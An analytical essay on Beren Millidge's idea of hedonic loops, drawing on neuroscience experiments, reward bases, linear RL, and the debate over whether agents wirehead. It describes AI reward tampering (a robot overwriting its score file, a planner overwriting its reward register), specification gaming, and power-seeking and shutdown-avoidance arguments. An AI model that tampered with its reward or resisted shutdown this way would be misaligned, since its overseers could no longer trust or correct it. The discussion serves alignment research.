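# Beren Millidge on hedonic loops and why agents do or do not wirehead

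## What Millidge argued in "Hedonic loops and taming RL"

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, published the blog post "Hedonic loops and taming RL" in April 2023. He was then Head of Research at Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and has since co-founded the AI company Zyphra.

Millidge argues that hunger, thirst and similar drives prove that a fairly simple external controller can change a learning agent's goals while the agent is running, without retraining it. Most of the post is about animals, but he is interested in whether engineers could control AI systems the same way.

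### The terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour followed by a high numerical score, the reward, becomes more likely. Picture a mouse learning a maze with cheese at one end. The cheese supplies the reward. The mouse's policy is the learned rule that maps a situation to an action: at this fork, go left. Its value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward it can expect from a situation under that policy, so the last fork before the cheese has a high value although there is nothing to eat there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the value of a situation *s* under a policy π as

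V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where each *r* is the reward at one step, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards sit inside the formula. If they change, the old value function is an estimate of the wrong quantity, and this is the difficulty that occupies most of Millidge's post.

How bad the difficulty is depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A model-based agent plans with a learned model of the world, so if someone swaps the cheese for soap, it can put the new reward into the model and plan again. Model-free algorithms find good policies by trial and error, without trying to learn a model, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A model-free mouse acts from learned habits and values, so it would keep turning left until enough disappointing trips had lowered the old values.

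Three more terms describe ways an agent can get reward without serving the reward's purpose. Wireheading is acting to obtain the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward, like a person who presses a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure circuits instead of eating. In discussions of AI, it usually takes the form of reward tampering, which means altering the mechanism that computes or delivers reward, as when a cleaning robot overwrites the file holding its score. In specification gaming, the agent leaves that mechanism alone and scores well through an unintended solution to the task. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick at release, and it learned to stand the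 red brick on end and let go. Millidge's post mentions wireheading only in a footnote.

### The argument

A hedonic loop is a feedback loop that makes something less rewarding when the need for it is satisfied and more rewarding when a person is deprived of it. Millidge opens with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's moods to drift back to a baseline after good or bad fortune, but his worked example is eating. His argument has five steps.

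1. Animal drives rise and fall with need. A hungry animal looks for food and a full one leaves it alone. Almost every biological quantity has a healthy range, and maximising it would do the animal harm.
2. Behaviour follows the drive at once. The animal does not need a long run of unrewarding meals to learn that it is full.
3. Planning in the cortex cannot be the whole explanation, because insects have such loops and have no cortex. On Millidge's account they operate entirely by model-free RL.
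4. So there must be a model-free algorithm whose goals an outside loop can change at run time, that is, while the agent is operating. The algorithm must also be simple, since evolution arrived at it long before the neocortex.
5. Engineers could therefore build AI agents with levers of the same kind, and run "value programs" on them, Millidge's name for control schemes wrapped around a general learner.

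In mammals the outside loop runs largely through the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors signs of food in the blood and the stomach. It sends signals to the dopamine neurons, which, on the standard account, train a model-free policy in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that select actions. Millidge finds this puzzling because a policy trained on one set of rewards is specialised to them. Turning down the reward for food should therefore change behaviour slowly, through new learning, but real animals stop eating quickly.

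The argument depends most on step 3, since a planning animal would pose no puzzle. Millidge's second argument for this step is that if planning alone explained the behavior, the model-free system would constantly favor obsolete policies, and evolution would be unlikely to have kept tissue that uses so much energy. This argument is weaker than the one about insects, because habits of walking, grooming and grasping are useful whether an animal is hungry or full, and they might be reason enough to keep the tissue. The insect argument does not have this gap, but it depends on a factual claim about how insects choose.

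Millidge calls hedonic loops an "existence proof". If the five steps hold, some learning algorithm has adjustable goals, but the argument doesn't show which one. Millidge ranks identifying it among the most important unsolved questions in both RL theory and neuroscience. He offers two candidates, his own "reward bases" model and an older body of work called linear RL, but calls the evidence that such methods work at large scale speculative.

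The five steps also do not settle whether a more capable agent would wirehead. Millidge describes the brain's loops as almost entirely corrigible, meaning that the animal does not resist outside correction of its goals, but he does not know whether this would remain true of a creature able to reflect on its drives and modify itself. Some AI systems may have much more access to their own workings than an animal, which has little opportunity to rewire its hypothalamus.

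Step 2 may also have a simpler explanation, in which hunger is just another input and the animal has already learned what to do when that input is high. Its behaviour would then change at once without any change to the policy. Millidge accepts that this happens but denies that it is the full explanation, citing an experiment in which animals pursued a salt stimulus they had always found repulsive, the first time they were ever short of salt.

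### What a bite is worth

The loop makes the reward for eating depend on an animal's current energy level. Suppose the target level is 10 and the reward for a bite of food is the target minus the current level. A bite then gives a reward of 3 at level 7, 0 at level 10 and minus 2 at level 12, where the animal would do better not to eat. An agent with a fixed reward of 3 per bite would keep eating at all three levels, until the food ran out or it could no longer eat. Both agents maximise reward, and an observer could not tell them apart at level 7, where each gets 3 for a bite.

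Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, present a formal theory of the same shape. They define a drive, d(h), which is smallest when the internal state *h* is at its set point and grows with distance from it. The reward for eating an amount *k* is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = d(h) − d(h + k)

If the drive is half the squared distance from 10, the reward for a bite of size k at level h is k(10 − h) − k²/2. For small bites the second term is negligible, so the reward per unit eaten roughly follows the simple rule above. A bite of one unit gives a reward of 2.5 at level 7, −0.5 at level 10 and −2.5 at level 12. The reward at level 10 is negative because the bite overshoots the target.

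Yoshida and colleagues choose a drive that steepens with distance from 10, so the same amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal. If the drive were simply the distance from 10, a one-unit bite would be worth 1 at both level 7 and level 4, and a starving animal would want food no more than a slightly hungry one.

### Feedback as a brake on optimisation

Millidge had argued for such rewards on safety grounds in an earlier post, from November 2022. That post was about Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. Reward for eating is a reasonable proxy for health while food is scarce, but with a large surplus, an animal with a fixed reward for eating would eat itself to death. Millidge treats this as a miniature alignment problem that evolution addressed with a negative feedback loop.

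He then proposes wrapping other rewards in the same kind of loop. The better an AI system does at one goal, the less it gains from doing still better, until another goal is worth more and the system switches to it. The system then doesn't pursue any single goal so far that it pushes the world away from the conditions under which the reward made sense. He acknowledges that someone has to set the thresholds and slopes so that the gains shrink early enough, and that the system needs some way of estimating when it has gone too far.

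Millidge gives obesity as an example of a brake with the wrong settings. Food is now more plentiful, richer in calories and better tasting than it was when human appetite evolved, which in effect raises the reward while the loop stays the same. He contrasts this with thirst, since people do not develop an equivalent condition from drinking too much water. Obesity seems the more instructive case for an AI designer, because a system that changes its surroundings is likely to meet conditions its designers never tuned it for.

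The other exception he grants is that an agent whose preferences change can be exploited over time. In the example, an agent at level 12 has no use for a bite and would give it away. Some hours later, at level 7, it would pay up to 3 to get it back. A trader could repeat this indefinitely. Millidge thinks the danger is modest, since the agent has to get hungry again before each round. The danger is smaller still for an agent with any foresight, which would keep the bite for later. Homeostatic learners can have foresight. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, an agent learned to start shivering when it heard a bell that signaled coming cold.

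Millidge concedes that a changing reward can always be rewritten as a fixed one. A reward r(x) that varies with the animal's condition becomes r(x, u), where *x* is the external situation and *u* the internal state. "Food is worth 3 now and 0 later" becomes "food at level 7 is worth 3 and food at level 10 is worth 0", which is true at all times. Since the internal state depends on what has happened to the animal, this amounts to a fixed reward over whole histories. Yoshida and colleagues set up their agents this way, with a state that combines the internal and the external, and they report a proof that, with discounting, maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising deviation from the set point. So a homeostatic agent can be a maximiser in the strict sense. Millidge objects to the rewritten form on practical grounds, because a reward over histories is far too large to compute with.

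If the two descriptions are equivalent, the safety comes from the negative feedback, which is present in both, and not from changes in the reward. Millidge says this, and he is right. A reward of 3 per bite on weekdays and 30 on Sundays changes every week but would not stop anyone overeating.

### Bounded goals and power

In the 2023 post, Millidge also argues that hedonic loops produce satisficing, which means aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. He expects satisficing goals to be much safer than maximising ones if anyone can specify them robustly and keep them stable, especially if a broad range of outcomes counts as enough. He reasons that an agent with a bounded and easily met goal has less use for power and resources, so it is less subject to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all find these useful.

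Alex Turner, an alignment researcher known for theorems about power-seeking, objected in the comments that, depending on what "satisficing" means, the claim is not true in theory. His counterexample was the formal satisficer, an agent that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold of utility. He cited *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which introduces its argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A maximiser chooses death in two of them and fruit in four.

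If the agent in the maze is a satisficer with a threshold of 8, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so death is again favoured in two cases and survival in four. With a threshold of 4, death and a fruit are equally likely in four cases, and only the fruits qualify in the other two. No threshold favours death in more cases than it favours survival. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, which is roughly what power means in these theorems. The result requires only that changing the utilities can redirect the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, and it doesn't depend on how hard the agent optimises.

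Turner added that he did not think these particular arguments applied to the real-world policies people describe as satisficing, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Turner's formal satisficer has no feedback loop and is indifferent between a modest plan and an extravagant one if both clear the threshold, whereas the animal at level 12 is worse off if it eats more.

Thorstad doubts that such theorems show much about any actual agent. He mainly criticises the 2021 result, which Turner and Tadepalli generalise, that most ways of shuffling the rewards make an agent avoid shutdown. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now prefer to enter the network. So either there is an easy way to neutralise agents, or counting states is a poor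 guide to what they do. He also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them.

That objection partly helps Millidge, since what matters is how an agent would act given the particular reward in a hedonic loop. The animal with a target of 10 gains nothing from an eleventh unit of energy, but it would gain from a guarantee that its level never again falls to 7, which a full, locked granary would provide. So the loop removes the motive to consume without limit but leaves some motive to secure the supply. How strong that motive is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A model-free agent of the kind Millidge has in mind would guard a granary only if its training had rewarded similar behavior.

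## How behaviour can follow a changed reward without retraining

A hedonic loop restrains an animal only if its behaviour promptly follows the changed reward. Millidge's main evidence that this can happen before any new learning is the salt experiment. He credits it to "Morrison and Berridge", but Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan ran it.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound, and a tube then delivered a pulse of 9% salt water, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever preceded sugar water and a third preceded nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to get either fluid, so this was Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns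 that one event predicts another, rather than instrumental learning, in which it learns that its own action brings a result.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected a diuretic and a hormone that mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency, a state none of the rats had ever been in.

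The next day they presented the levers without any fluid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them keener on levers in general. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the test day.

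The rats in the experiment received injections under the skin and then chased a lever. Millidge instead describes an intervention on circuits in the hypothalamus, and in a comment he says that mice chased salt water. The lever matters because the rats had no salt water to taste when it first appeared after the injections, so nothing could have taught them at that point that they would now like salt water.

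The result is a problem for the idea that hunger is just another input. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational systems, defended that idea in the comments as a description of model-free RL. He compared two gamblers. One plays three slot machines whose odds change without warning. The other plays machines that dispense food, friendship and rest, and doesn't notice when his own needs change. Both do better with an indicator light, and feelings of hunger or tiredness act as that light. But a gambler has to learn what the light means. The rats had never been short of sodium, so past reward could not have taught them how to respond to a signal that they were.

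### Did the rats plan?

Seth Herd, who has built neural network models of human decision-making, took the experiment as evidence of planning, in which the animal imagines an outcome and how it would feel. Millidge replied that the result fits both planning and a flexible model-free algorithm. He thinks the model-free algorithm is more likely because the response is so basic that regions below the cortex could control it.

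Robinson and Berridge take a position between these two. They write that the change requires model-based information, but that this need only be a sensory memory that the lever predicts saltiness. The rats had no memory of salt being good. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ represents the current state of the body. In the state in which the rats trained, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If that value is −2 and sodium depletion raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the lever's value rises to about 3.

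The formula does not explain why only the salt lever became attractive. Adding 5 to the third lever's value would have made it attractive too. So κ has to be specific to salt, and the rats must have stored that this lever goes with salt specifically, not just with something nasty. A learner that keeps a single number for each cue loses that information.

Whether such a memory counts as a model depends partly on the definition. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) reserve "model-based" for algorithms that learn how actions lead from one situation to another and use this to evaluate actions. The rats' actions had no effect on the salt, so by that definition the rats could have managed without a model. By Robinson and Berridge's broader usage, they had one. Under either definition, the rats' behaviour can be explained without supposing that they searched through possible plans.

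Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in separate rats. When sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, a region below the cortex involved in motivation, and by more than 550% in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Because the prefrontal cortex was active too, the experiment cannot show that a rat could do this without its cortex, and Millidge still has to rely on the insect evidence for that claim.

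Byrnes has a third explanation, which needs no planning. He proposes that the brain contains perhaps hundreds of small learned predictors, each forecasting something about the body, such as whether a salty taste is imminent. The forecasts go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where inborn circuits turn them into a motivating or demotivating signal according to the body's condition. In the salt experiment, the forecast stays the same after the injections, but the inborn response to it changes. Byrnes calls this at least vaguely akin to Millidge's reward bases. The mechanism works for salt because animals had already evolved a circuit for salt shortage, so the experiment is not evidence that an animal can adopt an arbitrary new goal at once.

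### When the animal has to taste first

Byrnes contrasts the salt result with experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which some rats failed to adjust. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected. Only rats that had earlier drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain. The animal has to learn by experience what an outcome is worth to it in the new state, which psychologists call incentive learning.

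The difference depends on more than whether the reward is salt or water. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which sodium-depleted rats did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again. In another study they cite, depletion did increase pressing on a lever paired with salt. They suggest that the result depends on having a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive.

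Byrnes puts more weight on delay. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the salt arrived when the lever withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. Byrnes proposes that forecasts about the body fade over a few seconds and a few intervening steps, while the general learned value of an action survives much longer gaps.

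Balleine had found support for this by accident. Some of his rats had learned to work for food while hungry. When he tested them full, they kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. The smell of food at the flap might explain the difference, but a later, more deliberate experiment also found that rats needed incentive learning much less for almost immediate consequences than for distant ones.

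This seriously qualifies Millidge's "existence proof". The rat's behaviour adjusts at once at the flap, but not at the lever, which comes a few steps earlier in the same task. If an engineer reduced a reward and got this pattern, the agent would keep working towards the old goal and lose interest when it got there.

### Reward bases

Millidge's own candidate for the missing algorithm began as work in 2021 and appeared as a preprint in 2022, before the 2024 journal paper. The agent keeps a separate value function for each kind of reward and weights them by its current needs. Write the total reward as

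r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x) + …

where r₁ might be food, r₂ water, and each *m* the strength of the matching need. Put this into the definition of value, with x′ for the next situation, and collect the terms for each reward:

V(x) = E[r(x) + γr(x′) + …]
= m₁E[r₁(x) + γr₁(x′) + …] + m₂E[r₂(x) + γr₂(x′) + …] + …
= m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

The derivation uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It assumes that one fixed policy generates the path in every term, and that the agent's needs stay as they are now. A hungry agent will therefore overrate a future with ten meals, valuing the tenth as highly as the first.

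Each value function learns from its own prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected of that reward and what it got:

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

The formula does not include the agent's needs, so a hungry agent can learn where the water is. The model also accounts for the salt experiment. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt. If the weight on salt is −2, the lever is worth −2. When salt depletion changes the weight to 3, the lever's value becomes 3 without any new learning.

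Millidge and colleagues illustrate the method on a 6 × 6 grid with three objects. An agent wandered at random for 1,000 steps and learned a value function for each object. It could then immediately compute values for a new set of preferences, such as full weight on the first object, half on the second and none on the third. An older method, the successor representation, can also do this, but it stores how often the agent expects to visit each square from each starting square. That takes 1,296 numbers on this grid, while the three value functions take 108.

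In this basic form, the model predicts that rats are more flexible than they are. According to the model, Dickinson and Balleine's rats would have learned the lever's value for water while they were hungry, and should have preferred that lever as soon as they were thirsty. They did not. Byrnes's fading forecasts would explain this result, but the separate values would then no longer extend back along a chain of actions, which they must do to be useful for control.

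### The fixed policy

Assuming a fixed policy can make an agent choose badly even when its learning works perfectly. Suppose that at the start of a maze, going Left gives 0.4 units of water, while going Right leads to a second choice between 1 unit of food and 1 unit of water. An agent that has been seeking food has learned to go Right and take the food. If it has also sampled Left a few times, its separate value functions correctly record that Left brings 0.4 water and that Right brings none under its present policy. If the agent then becomes thirsty, it compares 0.4 with 0, goes Left, and misses the full unit of water it could have reached by going Right.

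| First move | Water value, learned while seeking food | Water value, learned by choosing at random | Most water available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Random exploration, as in the grid example, works here because 0.5 is more than Left's 0.4. It would fail if Left gave 0.6. Learning the best achievable value for each reward separately can also fail. Suppose Left gave 0.6 of both food and water, and the agent wanted both equally. The separate best values for Right would be 1 food and 1 water, which add up to 2, but the agent can take only one of them. It would go Right and get a total of 1, when Left would have given it 1.2.

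The agent instantly gets the value of its old policy under the new rewards. Acting on those values is often an improvement, but the result can be far from the best policy. Millidge therefore overstates the case in the post when he writes that once the agent has the combined values, picking the action with the highest value gives an optimal policy. The 2024 paper also goes too far when it refers to instant generalisation of the optimal value function. An animal whose needs have varied during learning should do better than the food-seeker in the maze, because its experience covers more of what it might later want.

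Millidge and colleagues also looked for reward bases in the brain. If their model is right, individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others, whereas in the standard account they all signal one overall error. The team knew of only one published dataset that could test this, with 19 neurons from a single monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to the juice pictures and others more to the banana pictures, in addition to tracking how much the monkey valued each reward overall.

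Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. The experiment varied the reward but not the monkey's needs, so it offers evidence on whether separate error signals exist, but not on whether hunger reweights them. Millidge and colleagues also cite insect studies in which different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water and courtship. These studies better support the idea that simple nervous systems keep rewards separate, but they don't show how the animal combines them either.

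### Linear RL

Millidge later concluded that with reward bases he had been rederiving, "badly", the beginnings of linear RL, which dates from around 2007 to 2012. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, explains the central trick. An ordinary RL agent picks an action, such as left or right. Todorov's agent directly picks the probabilities of what happens next, and pays for moving them away from the passive dynamics, the probabilities that would hold if it did nothing. The cost of each step is

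q(x) + KL(u‖p)

where q(x) is the cost of being in situation *x*, *p* the passive probabilities, *u* the ones the agent chooses, and KL a standard measure of how far *u* departs from *p*.

Todorov's example is a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average. Forcing it to land tails every time costs 0.69, all of it for control. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, which brings the total down to 0.38.

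With costs of this form the agent does not need to search over actions. Let v(x) be the lowest total cost it can expect from *x* onwards, and let z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of *x*. The best policy moves to each next situation with probability proportional to p times z, and the desirabilities satisfy

z(x) = e^(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

where the sum runs over possible next situations. The equation is linear in *z*, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution. An agent that has solved the trip to food and the trip to water can combine them without solving anything new.

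Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, sets out the conditions. The component problems must share their passive dynamics, their running costs q and their set of end points, and may differ only in the final cost at each end point. If R stands for the final reward (minus the final cost), the combined problem has

e^R = w₁e^(R₁) + w₂e^(R₂)

So the exponentials of the final rewards add, rather than the rewards themselves. If one component gives an end point a reward of 2 and the other gives it 0, weights of one half produce a reward of log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43, whereas the ordinary average is 1. With rewards of 10 and 0, the result is about 9.3, whereas the average is 5. Millidge's statement that a linear combination of two policies is optimal for a linear combination of their reward functions is therefore too loose.

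The error would matter to anyone building a hedonic loop. If only the food component contributes to an end point's reward, halving its weight lowers that reward by 0.69, whether it was 2 or 10. Lowering a reward of 10 to 0 requires cutting the weight to about 1/22,000 of its original value. The rat formula has the same structure, because adding log κ to a reward multiplies its exponential by κ.

Linear RL solves the maze that reward bases could not solve. Suppose the rewards are ten times larger, so that a thirsty agent gets 4 for Left, 0 for the food and 10 for the water, and the passive dynamics are a coin toss at each fork. The desirability of Left is e⁴, about 55. That of the fork on the right is (e⁰ + e¹⁰)/2, about 11,000, so the agent goes Right 99.5% of the time. With the original rewards of 0.4, 0 and 1, it would go Right only 55% of the time, because the penalty for departing from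 a coin toss is then large compared with the reward it could gain.

An agent can learn these desirabilities without a model by wandering at random. But if it pursues food while learning, its experience is a biased sample, and it has to correct for the bias. Todorov notes that this correction requires a model of the passive dynamics. For an animal that is nearly always pursuing something, linear RL is therefore less model-free than Millidge's argument requires.

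A commenter on the post objected to combining policies at all. A driver at a junction may want to turn left or right, but not to take the average of the two. The commenter suggested that each drive could instead produce a plan, and the agent could select one and carry it out. Herd replied that the basal ganglia are thought to do something like this, letting one plan through while suppressing close competitors.

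The objection is right about averaging muscle commands, but Todorov's discrete policies combine as probabilities. An even mixture of "left" and "right" goes each way half the time and never drives straight on. Each component is weighted in proportion to its desirability at the agent's current position, so a car that has started left will tend to continue left. Even with continuous movement, the combination need not be a compromise. When Todorov mixed the controllers for two distant targets in a simulated arm, the hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch if knocked off course. Placing the targets closer together would have produced a blend.

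The theorem's conditions are harder to meet in an animal. Hunger changes what food is worth throughout a trip, but the theorem covers only changes to the reward at the end. The equation also stops being linear when the agent discounts future rewards, as agents in most RL theory do. Millidge acknowledges that the theorem applies to a restricted class of problems. He points to later experiments in which neural-network policies combined fairly well outside that class, and suspects that this is because deep networks are close to linear.

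Other researchers have since proposed linear RL as a theory of dopamine. *Optimal composition of multiple value functions*, a 2025 preprint, suggests that dopamine trains the brain to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy. This default policy plays the same role as Todorov's passive dynamics. In the preprint's simulations, adding the penalty let an agent combine separately learned values optimally, adapt quickly when its priorities changed, and explore more safely when threats were present. The proposal's predictions about real dopamine neurons still need testing.

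## Why an agent would or would not seek its own reward signal

An agent whose behaviour follows its needs could still wirehead, pursuing the reward signal directly. In a footnote, Millidge calls hedonic loops one of the brain's main defences against wireheading and credits them with "surprising but partial success".

Hedonic loops make a repeated pleasure fade, so nobody can keep their reward high by eating delicious food all day. Millidge adds that people seldom fight their loops, and those who do tend to get around the loop without changing its target. For example, a person with bulimia eats, which reduces hunger, and then vomits, so the body absorbs few of the calories. But Millidge suspects that many people would remove their loops if they could, so that they could enjoy pleasure without building up tolerance.

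### What an electrode is worth to a full animal

Suppose the animal's target level is 10 and a bite is worth 10 minus its current level. If it starts at 7 and each bite raises the level by 1, successive bites are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it collects 6 units of reward and stops. Now suppose it has a lever, and each press adds 5 to the reward signal after the loop has set the value of food. Four presses bring 20 and a hundred bring 500, however full the animal is. The animal would leave the lever to eat only if its level fell below 5, where a bite is worth more than a press. If each press added 12, the animal would never leave, because even at level 0 a bite is worth only 10.

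Some rats have behaved like that last animal. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered electrical self-stimulation in 1953, after an electrode missed its target in one rat's brain and the rat kept returning to where it had received the current. Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward* describes a rat that averaged over 2,000 lever presses an hour for 26 hours. When rats could get food only in a chamber that also offered strong stimulation, they worked for the stimulation and starved.

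The starving rats chose current over food, but this does not show that a full stomach leaves the value of current unchanged. Shizgal and Conover (1996) describe direct tests of that in *On the neural computation of utility*. Each rat had an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a tube that delivered sugar water into its mouth, and a second tube that could drain it from the stomach. The rat could touch one spout for sugar or another for a train of electrical pulses. The rats valued both rewards on a common scale and could add them together. One rat preferred the current to sugar alone only once the train reached 48 pulses, and to sugar combined with 43 pulses only once it reached 68.

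The rats then chose between current alone and the same current with sugar. With the stomach tube open, they preferred the combination throughout a 30-minute session. With it closed, they took in about 30 ml, a very large meal for a rat, and the preference disappeared. Two rats ended up choosing the current alone. Yet the rats worked about as hard for current alone after the meal as before it. Sodium depletion raised the value of salt water but did not change the value of the current. Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Differential effects of postingestive feedback on the reward value of sucrose*, also ruled out the possibility that the full stomach was just punishing the rats. So at these sites, pressing the lever keeps adding the same amount of reward when the rat is full.

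Shizgal and Conover give a reason to expect this in any brain with several needs. Hunger should raise the value of sugar without raising that of salt, so it has to act while the brain still represents the two separately. The brain then has to reduce each to a single number to choose between them, and an electrode that acts at this later stage bypasses the loops. An artificial agent with a loop for each goal and one total reward would have the same weakness, which a further loop acting on the total could fix. Millidge's hedonic treadmill sounds like such a loop, but a rat that keeps pressing for 26 hours shows little sign of one.

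The drained stomach shows that a hedonic loop can fail without an electrode. Sugar remained rewarding because little of it stayed in the body. An animal stuck at level 7 would likewise get a reward of 3 for every bite as long as it kept eating. The loop fails the same way in bulimia.

Some electrodes seem to lie inside the loop. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that food deprivation often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites where the current also made animals eat. Shizgal reports that long-term food restriction has this effect at only some sites. He also cautions that frantic pressing need not mean that a rat feels pleasure. These rats worked for the current only after experimenters had exposed them to it, so their behavior is poor evidence on whether an animal that had never felt it would want it.

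### Pizza and the reward button

Turner argues that most agents would not seek their own reward signal. His 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. In his example, a person goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward. Credit assignment, which works out what led to the reward, then strengthens thoughts such as "The pizza shop is nearby". The person becomes more inclined to seek pizza without necessarily coming to desire the reward signal. If the person had been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, that thought would have grown stronger too, and enough repetitions could produce a wireheader.

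Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts away trash. Eventually the robot understands the button well enough to foresee that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press, and that it would then put away less trash. Because it has come to care about putting away trash, it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason. They care about their dogs, for instance, and would stop caring if they wireheaded.

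He also answers two arguments for expecting agents to seek reward. The first is that certain RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. The second is that training selects for high reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks reward.

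These replies show that training need not produce a reward-seeker, but they don't show that it won't. The robot's restraint also depends on its ability to predict what pressing the button will do. If it bumps the button early in training, before it has that ability, credit assignment will make it press again, much as happened with the rats. Turner advises keeping the button away from it until then.

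One of his footnotes is awkward for his position. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the pizza to pizza without the reward, but he guesses in the footnote that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He distinguishes pleasure from the brain's reward signal, and one choice about pizza doesn't show a reliable preference. Still, if his guess is right, many people want the pleasure itself to some degree, even if it is seldom their main motive.

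### Shards as cached behaviour

Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope built shard theory on this view of reward. A shard is a learned influence on behaviour that particular contexts trigger, such as a tendency to reach for trash when it is in view. Millidge writes that he was at first confused about why an agent trained on reward would not seek reward. He found the answer in a distinction he draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser searches for the best response each time, as a chess program does when it examines possible moves. An amortised optimiser learns a function from past cases and applies it to new ones with little computation. In an amortised agent, all the optimising for reward happened during training, and the trained policy generalises from what worked.

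Millidge applied this to shard theory in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023). On his reading, a shard is a fairly independent part of a neural network that stores one previously rewarded behaviour. It becomes active in situations like those where the behaviour was rewarded, and competes with other shards to control the output.

He thinks it is an open empirical question whether networks divide up this way. A network might instead be one big circuit, in which every reward slightly alters everything. When he wrote, researchers had found tightly intertwined circuits in an image-recognition network but some more separable ones in language models. Almost nobody had examined the inside of a large network trained with policy gradients.

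Turner's main claim does not depend on shards being separable, because a single tangled circuit could also generalise from rewarded behaviour without representing reward. Without separable shards, however, it is harder to predict which values an agent will protect, or to adjust one value without disturbing the rest.

Agents can also combine both kinds of optimisation, which is a larger complication. Millidge says people act on autopilot in familiar situations and plan when a task is new and important. One commenter had a similar understanding of shards, in which some trigger actions directly and others compete for control of a planner.

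### When planning leads to the signal

Millidge writes that for direct optimisers, reward "is very much the optimization target". *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the rats' lever with a theoretical result by Ring and Orseau, who showed that RL agents would choose to use a "delusion box" that let them increase the reward they observed. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising planner that no computer could run, would wirehead, but he doubts that this reveals much about practical systems.

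Even a direct optimiser that plans to maximise reward need not seek the reward signal itself. Suppose it compares two plans. One completes the task and earns 3, while the other leaves the task undone and overwrites the reward register with 100. If the planner scores plans by what it predicts the register will read, it chooses the second and wireheads. If it instead applies its present reward function to the predicted state of the world, it chooses the first, because an unfinished task scores 0.

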